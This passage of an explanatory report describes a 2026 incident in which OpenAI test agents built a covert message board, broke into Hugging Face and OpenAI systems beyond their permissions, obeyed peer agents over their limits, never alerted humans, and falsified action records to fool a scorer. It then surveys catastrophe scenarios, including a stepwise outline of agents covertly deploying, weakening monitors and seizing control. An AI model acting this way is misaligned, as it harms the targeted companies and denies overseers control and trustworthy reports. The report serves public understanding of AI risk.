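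Agents had also been leaving notes for one another in training since May. OpenAI erased the notes when it rebuilt the software store in early July, but it had trained the research model while the earlier message board existed, and the model had already learned the habit. Its agents set up a new board within days. This was a feedback loop, because what agents did in one run helped shape the model OpenAI used in the next.

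The longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to look for ways out of its isolated computer and to find the board. Of the tasks that agents discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that no model had ever solved, though these made up only 22% of all tasks. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved.

The board also let agents divide the work. When the agent that had started it was running low on budget, it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and much more budget left. The successor reasoned that it should delegate, and sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

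Agents then began to put the group's aims ahead of their own tasks. Some experiments were likely to ruin the chances of any agent that ran them, so the coordinators looked for volunteers with little budget left. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay. Another replied that the first agent had already spoiled its own result, and that the experiment "saves hundreds". The first agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it appears to have gone ahead.

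Goals could spread this way even when an agent had recognised they were wrong. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as though someone with authority had approved the plan.

OpenAI had trained its models to share work with other agents through an official tool, and thinks this habit carried over to the improvised board. Accepting instructions from other agents is useful when a person has set up the team. In July, nobody had set one up, and the agents had no good way to tell a legitimate instruction from one that another agent in the same position had made up.

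### The agents that refused

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined the attack. This figure covers agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them may have taken part only briefly.

Most of the agents understood the rules. The test's instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it." The attack was therefore misaligned in the strict sense. However, OpenAI has not published the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so outsiders must rely on the investigators' description.

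Some agents refused. After reading the board, one called the others' conduct "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another identified the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and stayed away. A third kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart the company's machines. According to OpenAI, a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Neither account gives the number of agents that refused, and the remaining 10% of the 533 may include some that were busy with something else.

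Agents could also enforce limits on one another. One of them proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset from a system the group had broken into, and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email had found the Hugging Face credentials and extracted the first confidential data, so its ethical limits evidently did not cover breaking into a company.

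None of the agents told a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered raising the alarm but did nothing. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw nobody to report to. The hundreds of witnesses were copies of two models with much the same training, so their failures to report were correlated, and a report was less likely than it would have been from hundreds of independent witnesses. Laboratory studies have also found that agents tend to follow a majority, which would make an objector less likely to act.

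### What the group added

Attackers benefit from large numbers even if they never communicate. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each of 700 agents has a 1 in 200 chance of finding a way into a company's systems. If they work separately, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds, and on average three or four will. If they share what they find, a single success can let in all 700.

Individual agents made the main discoveries in the attack on Hugging Face. One found the credentials and the first way to extract data, and another was the first to run its own commands on the company's servers. A single capable agent might have done as much, although both agents had used leads from the board. The group gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters less than 13 hours after that first command.

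Wijk and colleagues think the group also reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. The clearest examples are experiments that only make sense in a group. An agent shuts down when it submits its answer, so it can't use anything it learns about the scoring at that point. Agents that were about to finish arranged on the board to pass this information to the others, and the group learned part of the command that ran the scorer this way.

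The investigators are cautious about this judgement, saying that without further experiments it's hard to know how difficult the milestones were. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and some of the coordination may have distracted them more than it helped. They also got in each other's way. One complained that others had ignored its requests to pause, and another gave the group about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead.

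A proper comparison would mean giving one agent the same total budget as the whole group and seeing how far it got. The investigators could not try this because OpenAI had cut off access to the research model after the attack.

Unlike a single long-running agent, the group could also build on an agent's work after that agent's budget ran out, because the others still had its notes. Stopping the agents that made a discovery was therefore not enough to keep others from using it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the software store.

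### The damage

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one, according to OpenAI. They took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They modified one private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. They also misused an account at another, unnamed company and an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service.

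On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

The attack was a serious incident for the security teams involved, but the harm was limited to a few technology companies and was far from catastrophic. Nothing in either account suggests that anyone was hurt. Forlini notes that a similar breach at a bank or hospital could be much worse. The agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it might hold information about their test, not because it was an easy or harmless target. If they had expected to find that information at a hospital, only their own scruples and the hospital's security could have prevented a similar attack there.

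### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
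| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the software store, and staff found signs that an intruder had administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed security tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to the agents' activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to the break-in |

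OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. By 27 June, some of its staff knew that agents were communicating and which test they came from. But a week later, the leaders responding to the outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

The agents attacked because the model was misaligned, but OpenAI's decisions made the attack possible. The company gave a persistent model impossible tasks, switched off safeguards and restarted the test after a serious breach. Critics thought its first announcement drew attention away from these decisions. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

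Better monitoring might have prevented the attack. OpenAI already used AI models to check the chains of thought of many other agents, but not of those in this test. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, which is encouraging for this kind of monitoring. But OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident, so the result doesn't show how well it would catch something new. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the test.

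### How much an internal test can show

OpenAI describes the attack as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which persistent models faced impossible tasks and received persuasive messages from other agents. Its customers' agents work under different conditions. They are told to stay within bounds, and other software can block dangerous requests or review risky actions.

After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model working on ExploitGym tasks tried to break into computers it had no permission to use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's production set-up could make these attempts more than 100 times less frequent than the simpler instructions it uses for research models. OpenAI's automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked.

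A 100-fold drop is large, but the number of agents that attack also depends on how many are running. Suppose 5% of 20,000 test agents, or 1,000, would attack other computers. A 100-fold drop would reduce that to 10, but if a company then ran 10 million agents at the lower rate, 5,000 would attack. They would probably be less dangerous than the original 1,000, since they would have different tasks and customers and might never find one another. OpenAI gives only the relative drop, so nobody outside the company knows how close the measured tendency is to zero.

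More than one model took part in the attack, including a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the public one. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had generally tended to improvise message boards since at least May, and agents from other companies have done the same. According to The Decoder, METR had also documented dozens of other incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions.

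The attack is weak evidence about what ChatGPT is likely to do for an ordinary customer, but much stronger evidence about what can happen inside an AI company, where the newest models often run before anyone has finished making them safe. Hugging Face suffered a break-in even though OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last.

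### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company limited them to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data they saw came from the last week of that period. They could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their remit also excluded the later break-in at OpenAI.

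OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. The investigators say that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they were conscious, while negotiating edits, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

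The investigators needed the free access because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the transcripts, although the same model had taken part in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change as a harmless one. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but say they might not have noticed if it had.

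Commenters on LessWrong criticised these terms. One said that the team was far too small and its remit far too narrow, and asked why nobody outside the company was investigating the break-in at OpenAI. Another argued that a report its subject can redact is not independent at all, particularly when its authors need the company's goodwill to investigate the next incident. This commenter praised their work and wanted them to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. A third defended OpenAI, noting that it had twice invited the investigators back when they needed more data.

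The transcripts the investigators had on the second visit covered only about 30% of the agents' relevant activity, while those on the third covered more than 90%. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified small parts of the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small tests. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, and they rarely wrote about deceiving people.

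OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The monitors may use a different set of logs, but neither account explains the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters because investigators of any future incident will depend on such records.

The restrictions cast more doubt on the report's completeness than on the truth of its main findings. Much of the report is unflattering to OpenAI, and its central figures match the company's own account. But it left out some questions, including how ordinary training produced a model that behaved like this, which is the most important one for judging future risk. The public has only OpenAI's explanation of that.

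### What OpenAI stopped and changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down everything running on the research model and its relatives, though it found one more version still in use on 29 July. It also paused reinforcement learning for its newest models intended for release. Some work had resumed by late August, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI says this came at significant cost.

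OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its test computers and reduced their internet access. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the training or testing unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might have changed what happened on 27 June, when the test continued despite a genuine alert, if OpenAI had classed that alert as severe.

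Other changes address the causes of the behaviour. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for help, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It could also retire ExploitGym for good, as some LessWrong commenters urged, since so many of its tasks are impossible. That would make this failure less likely, but agents in ordinary use will also sometimes face impossible tasks and need to be able to give up.

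Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for details of the attack so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In late August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter warning that the world had only a "limited window" to prepare for AI-powered cyberattacks, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). METR asked AI companies to keep systematic records of agents' misconduct and open the worst cases to deeper investigation.

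OpenAI's published plans do not mention training agents to report one another. The company is relying on its monitors to detect the next improvised message board. But any agent using this one could have reported it on the first evening, more than two days before the attack, if it had a way to contact a person.

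## Scenarios in which many failures add up to a catastrophe

None of the cases so far came close to a catastrophe, but researchers have described three ways failures like these could lead to one. Institutions could gradually stop serving people, many automated systems could break down together during a crisis, or copies of a model could secretly take control of the company that made them.

### Institutions that no longer need people

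The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the slow version in *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because nobody can quickly test whether the help succeeded. Machine learning works by trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to advance easily measured goals much faster than hard-to-measure ones.

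Institutions then get more and more of what they measure. A police force that tries to reduce complaints may at first do this by policing better. With more powerful software, it may find it easier to hide its failures or discourage people from complaining. Christiano thinks people will notice such problems for a while and choose better proxies, but that the system will eventually become too complex for them to correct unaided. They will then hand the corrections to AI that also pursues something measurable.

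He doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and experts could reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' aims were any worse than those of shareholders. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. The scenario is existential in Grey and Segerie's sense because people permanently lose the ability to shape their own future, even if nobody dies.

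*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people fairly well today partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, even if its leaders care nothing for them. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies would lose a large part of their reason to look after people, and people would lose the wages and the power to strike that they could use to object.

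This can happen without anyone planning it. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions may lose customers to faster firms that don't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with less choice about using AI. Companies that profit from automation can use some of the money to win over politicians and the public.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it to workers. If output grows to 1,000 and the workers' share falls from 60% to 10%, they earn 100, two-thirds more than before. But if AI companies' demand for land and energy triples the price of food and housing, the workers' higher pay buys only about 56% as much food and housing as before.

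Taxes on AI profits could fund a generous income for everyone. People would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes or their work, and they would have only their votes to stop it from cutting the payments.

Kulveit and colleagues use "aligned" in the outcome-based sense, calling a society aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their scenario could happen even if every AI were perfectly aligned with its owner in the strict sense. They conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions won't be enough, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the scenario.

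### A breakdown during a crisis

The second half of Christiano's essay concerns AI systems that seek influence, such as money, access or authority, whatever their other goals. Training could produce such systems by accident, because a system that seeks influence has good reason to do its tasks well and earn people's trust. Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which suggests it could be common. But training changes a model gradually, so the model may learn roughly the right goals before it is capable enough to fake them.

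Testing would not easily remove systems that seek influence. If developers keep the systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved is the best way for a system to gain influence. The people checking it need to understand more than it does, and if they automate the checks, the checking software may also seek influence.

In one scenario, the breakdown comes during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. AI systems that behaved well because institutions rewarded them no longer have that incentive when the institutions begin to fail. A few stop doing what people intended, which worsens the crisis. Other systems then face conditions unlike any in their training and fail too, and frightened people add to the confusion. In a quieter version, generals issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

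This account combines two kinds of failure. Ordinary systems with no hidden aims may perform badly in unfamiliar conditions, as trading programs did in May 2010. Other systems may seek influence, and only this second kind of failure explains why the damage would be permanent, because people could switch off systems that had merely failed and rebuild without them. Christiano worries that after the breakdown, people would share the world with many capable systems that they could no longer remove.

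### A covert group inside an AI company

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, described in August 2026 how copies of a model might take control together. In outline, the scenario runs as follows:

1. Agents inside an AI company start a covert deployment, meaning that they keep running on its computers without its knowledge.
2. They weaken the monitoring and security systems that could find them.
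3. They bring newer and more capable models into the group, and try to make sure that those models serve it.
4. The company hands more of its work to these models, including the development of AI, until the group effectively runs the company.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the company's models, and the group uses this position to seize power.

Cotra expected the most advanced agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, or by the end of February 2027. She was not forecasting a takeover in that time, though some readers thought she was. But she wrote that the July attack felt more than halfway from the reward hacking researchers had seen six months earlier to a full takeover.

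It is unclear what "halfway" means here. The July agents wanted to pass a test and wrote openly about what they were doing, whereas a takeover would require a lasting desire for control and much more secrecy. Cotra acknowledges that the agents made little effort to hide from people, but thinks they easily could have, because the tricks they were developing to fool the automatic scorer would also have altered the records that human investigators read.

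The forecast will also be hard to check. It concerns what agents are able to do, so it could be right even if no agent tries. And a successful covert deployment might go unnoticed. Researchers could learn more by building a copy of a company's computer network, instructing agents to stay hidden in it, and measuring how long the usual monitoring takes to find them.

Of the three routes, this one depends least on conditions in the rest of the world at the start. A covert group needs only one company that relies heavily on its own models, whereas gradual disempowerment requires a transformed economy.

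### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as in the classic example of a superintelligent AI that kills everyone while trying to make as many paperclips as possible. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These disruptions are harms that researchers usually call social or ethical, such as manipulation, misinformation, discrimination, surveillance and job losses.

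The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which excludes accumulative catastrophes. Kasirzadeh thinks this definition has led people to treat social harms and existential risks as separate subjects, when social harms might cause existential risks.

Christiano's breakdown scenario fits the accumulative pattern well, because growing dependence on AI makes society fragile and a crisis then sets off the collapse. In his scenario where humans slowly lose influence, the harm also accumulates, but it needs no final shock. Cotra's scenario builds up over months or years and ends in a decisive seizure of power.

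Whether small harms accumulate depends on how quickly society repairs them. As an invented example, suppose that AI does D units of damage to society's resilience every year, and that each year society repairs a fraction r of the damage that has built up. The damage stops growing when a year's repairs equal a year's harm, at a level of

D / r.

If D is 2 and society repairs 20% of the damage each year, the damage levels off at 10. If repairs slow to 5% a year, it climbs towards 40, even though AI does the same amount of harm each year. Suppose society collapses if the damage reaches 50. Society would survive a war that adds 15 at the faster repair rate, but from about 35 years after repairs slowed, the same war would cause collapse.

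Nobody can measure resilience in units like these, and Kasirzadeh leaves finding the critical thresholds to later work. Without known thresholds, it is difficult to tell whether a society is approaching collapse or coping with a steady supply of problems, as societies always have.

### The argument in five premises

The three routes share most of an argument:

1. People widely deploy AI systems that pursue proxies, or other goals, that differ from what people want.
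2. Society comes to depend on these systems.
3. People become less able to notice and correct the systems' failures.
4. The failures happen together or make one another worse.
5. Society can't recover.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up to considerable doubt about the conclusion. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance of all five being true would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%.

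The first premise is well supported. Facebook ranked posts by a proxy that its own researchers criticised, and OpenAI released a flattering model to hundreds of millions of people. Such proxies are common. The disagreement is about the other four premises.

### Will society come to depend on AI?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", powerful but subject to the same delays as earlier inventions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of their work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Before a new ability can change the economy, companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators.

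In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan support this view with evidence collected by the journalist Derek Thompson. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

These are averages for a whole economy, and they could look normal for years while a few important institutions became heavily dependent on AI. Gradual disempowerment is supposed to be slow, so slow adoption doesn't rule it out. Slow adoption gives people more time to object, but they may not want to, because in Christiano's version most of them are getting richer. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, adds that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual. It accepts that some of Kapoor and Narayanan's policies may be right, though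 for different reasons.

Slow adoption offers even less protection against a covert group of agents. Kapoor and Narayanan note that someone who uses AI for an attack doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Agents already running inside an AI company don't have to wait either.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) also argues that employers underestimate how dependent on AI they have become, because a company that replaces staff with AI sees the savings at once but may not notice that it is losing the people who understand its systems. The insurer that let its claims assessors go is in the same position. The paper warns that whole institutions may lose abilities they will need later in this way. It describes a plausible mechanism but does not measure how much skill society has lost.

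Dependence on AI therefore seems likely to grow, though the speed is uncertain and will vary between sectors. For example, regulators may require a hospital to keep doctors who can work without AI, while an advertising agency has no such obligation.

### Can people still correct the failures?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that visible failures create strong incentives to fix them. A company whose product fails in public loses customers, and governments may step in if the company does nothing. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days of users' complaints, and it stopped the ExploitGym tests once it linked a break-in to its agents.

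This is a good objection where failures are visible and hurt the people who can fix them. It works less well for social media feeds, whose harms were hard to measure and took years to repair. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to adopt a more thorough solution. The next failure they see could then be too large to repair. He doesn't say how likely this is, and small failures can also persuade people to act. The July attack harmed only a few companies, but it led OpenAI to pause some of its most important training.

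Correcting failures also depends on courts, regulators and public offices, which AI may overload. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that demand on these bodies stays manageable because making a request takes effort. Writing an appeal takes time, so relatively few people do it and officials can read what they send. AI removes most of the work of writing but much less of the work of reading and deciding. Better alignment doesn't prevent the overload, which can happen even if every appeal is honest, polite and lawful.

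The problem predates chatbots. After the 2020 US election, activists sent election offices so many records requests that staff in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to neglect other work to find the documents.

A small increase in claims can overwhelm an office that is already nearly full. Suppose officials can decide 100 claims a day and receive 95. If AI raises the number they receive to 110, the backlog grows by 10 a day, or 2,500 in a working year. A fee that deters a fifth of applicants brings the number down to 88, which officials can handle. But if half of the applicants are poor, and the fee deters 30% of them and 10% of the others, poor people's share of applicants falls from 50% to 44%.

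Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a similar imbalance between producing false information and checking it. In January 2024, automated calls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire and told them not to vote in the primary. The calls were cheap to make, but tracing them took an investigation across several states. The calls were deliberate misuse, unlike most of the extra paperwork.

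The best evidence so far on overloaded public services is in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, by Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026). They searched 12 countries for surges in demand that officials or other reputable sources blamed on AI, and found 84 among 2,288 candidate services. In 87% of these surges, AI had made it easy to produce legally sophisticated text. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, saw cases rise by 55% in 2025 and attributed the increase largely to claims written with AI. A few of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

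But the strain was moderate, and the responses seem to have worked. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from submitting to a public consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to be enough in most cases. Their method can't show how common these surges are or how much of each one AI caused, and some began before ChatGPT existed. It also detects only surges in which someone noticed AI's involvement, so it probably misses others.

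These findings count against the idea that paperwork alone will bring governments down. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) reports a more sweeping claim by the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, that the design of AI is fundamentally incompatible with courts, universities and a free press. The 84 cases don't suggest anything so drastic, but they mostly concern extra demand from the public and provide little evidence about what happens when institutions themselves hand decisions to AI.

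But the quick solutions also matter for the third premise, because they can discourage complaints and appeals, which are among the main ways officials learn that something is wrong. Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly stops payments to some claimants, and a new fee discourages them from appealing. The agency hears about fewer errors and its figures improve, much as they would for Christiano's police force.

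Chin and colleagues divide control into sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The agency in this example can still decide and intervene, but it has lost part of its ability to sense. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control this way without any AI gaining it.

Offices can also restrict submissions without charging money. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) models human review in fields where mistakes are very harmful. It proposes combining a limit on submissions with a burden that applicants can't avoid by automating their work. In the model, reviewers are overwhelmed a median of three years later under this proposal than when supervision alone is strengthened. The advantage disappears if the burden stops deterring people within about six years. These numbers depend on assumed conditions, and the paper describes the proposal as a way to gain time.

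Correction is weakening in some places but not everywhere. AI can also help with correction, such as by sorting thousands of similar complaints so that an official notices the pattern. In a quarter of the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments had responded by introducing their own AI tools.

### Do failures coincide or compound?

Good evidence supports the fourth premise within a single market or company. Hiring models tend to misjudge the same people, trading programs have worsened one another's losses, and hundreds of copies of OpenAI's models joined the same attack. But Christiano's breakdown requires banks, hospitals, power grids and armies to fail during the same crisis. They could share a fault if they all used the same few models, but no AI failure has yet spread that far.

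Kulveit and colleagues expect harm to compound more slowly. An AI company that grows rich can influence elections, and a friendlier government can then loosen the rules, which makes the company richer still. But links between institutions can also limit harm. A government can break up a company, voters can replace the government, and newspapers can embarrass both. For the harm to compound, AI has to weaken these checks at about the same time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could, because these checks all depend on people whose work or attention AI might replace.

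So the premise is well supported on a small scale and speculative on the scale a catastrophe would require. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add one reason to take the larger version seriously, which is that societies need functioning institutions to make AI safe. Damage to a court or a regulator can therefore increase the harm from unrelated failures.

### Why recovery is the weakest premise

The last premise has the least evidence. Share prices recovered within half an hour in 2010, OpenAI restored the earlier version of ChatGPT in about a day, and Hugging Face locked out its attackers. Some damage remained each time, but no failure of an AI system has left a society unable to recover.

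Past recoveries don't prove that society would recover from many AI failures, because if a society had failed to recover, nobody would now be studying its case as one failure among many. Past societies also recovered while people still knew how to do the work themselves, and in 20 years people may no longer know how.

The premise also has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker one, that recovery comes too late, is enough for a catastrophe in which hundreds of millions die. Cities can't go without food and water for long, so a breakdown that engineers could repair in three months might still kill enormous numbers of people. An existential catastrophe requires the stronger version, that recovery never comes, and each of the three routes needs an extra assumption to explain why it wouldn't.

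The gradual disempowerment scenario assumes that people have lost every means of pressure. Christiano made the same point on the podcast AXRP (2021) by imagining that people had handed their work to 100 billion AI employees. People would have no alternative to these systems, the systems could stop anyone from removing them, and nearly everybody "doing anything in the world" would oppose a return to the old arrangement. This is persuasive if the AI employees have aims of their own. If they do what their owners want, people might still be unable to regain control, but they would be opposing the owners, and people have sometimes managed to tax, regulate or overthrow owners.

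In the breakdown, many systems must seek influence and be able to resist removal. In Cotra's scenario, the group must survive after people discover it. In July, agents broke back into OpenAI's software store, which is slight evidence that a group can return, but OpenAI soon stopped them.

Kapoor and Narayanan recommend investing in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that the internet became safer because companies improved their software and paid people to report flaws, not because governments restricted access to computers. They want the same help for schools, hospitals and power grids, which often have weak defences. This protection doesn't depend on predicting which system will fail.

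They acknowledge that resilience needs money and cooperation from many public bodies, and they call governments' efforts so far "underwhelming". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they also concede that they should have said more clearly that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as potential catastrophes. This brings them close to Kasirzadeh, who also thinks the outcome depends on how well society can absorb damage, but the two sides disagree about whether it will. In his presentation, Narayanan says "we're on track", with work still to do.

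Institutions could test this premise more directly than the others. A hospital could run for a day without its AI, much as some hospitals already rehearse for power cuts, and record what its staff could no longer do. If it repeated the exercise every year, it would learn whether its ability to recover was growing or shrinking. A bank that failed such a test would have to keep some staff it could otherwise replace. That is expensive, and its competitors might not do the same unless a regulator required it.

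### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is the broadest recent survey of expert opinion. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists estimated the harm that 24 kinds of AI risk might do over the next five years. They answered in three rounds and could revise their estimates after seeing each other's. They considered what might happen if governments and companies continued as they were, and if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

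These are the average estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from five of the risks:

| Risk | Current practices | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or cyberattack | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks by people using AI | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% |
| Races between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

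The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm without new precautions, and still gave every risk at least a 5% chance with them. Average severity was highest for dangerous capabilities, races, and weapons and cyberattacks, at about 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, halfway between "substantial" and "severe".

The study used a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the 800 million people in Grey and Segerie's definition, so its percentages are less alarming than they sound. It counted more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is roughly 0.1% of annual world output. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The highest of these is about a fiftieth of the experts' figure for misalignment, though the two groups answered different questions.

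The experts may also be unusually worried. They rated only the risks they felt they knew enough about, with between 34 and 163 experts rating each one. Earlier research found that specialists tend to give extreme events higher odds than skilled general forecasters do. However, the experts answered before the July 2026 attack, which may have made some of them more worried.

The study's separate estimates for 24 risks can't show how likely it is that at least one will cause a catastrophe, because that depends on how correlated the risks are. If each had a 5% chance of causing one, the combined chance would be about 71% with independent risks and 5% with perfectly correlated risks. The experts didn't estimate this combined chance, and the study includes a warning against inferring it from the separate figures.

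The estimates bear on the third premise. The experts thought that practical precautions would cut the risk from misalignment almost in half, so they evidently don't regard failures as impossible to correct. They were less hopeful about the concentration of power, which several saw as self-reinforcing because the companies that build AI are the best placed to profit from it.

Unsafe use and overreliance came eighth when the experts named the risks that worried them most, but only 20th when they rated severity. The low severity rating may be right if overreliance mostly leads to individual mistakes. But in the accumulative scenarios, overreliance does most of its damage by making other failures harder to repair, and experts who rated one risk at a time had little reason to count that effect.

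## Whether laws count accumulated harm or only single incidents

How a law defines large-scale AI harm determines whether slow damage counts. California's and New York's laws on the most powerful AI models treat harm as catastrophic only if it arises from a single incident. EU law also covers harm that builds up across millions of people, but the EU's cases against social media feeds were still at a preliminary stage in November 2026.

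### More than 50 people in a single incident

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or in doing more than $1 billion of damage to property. As the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill also states, the harm must arise "from a single incident". In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

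- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

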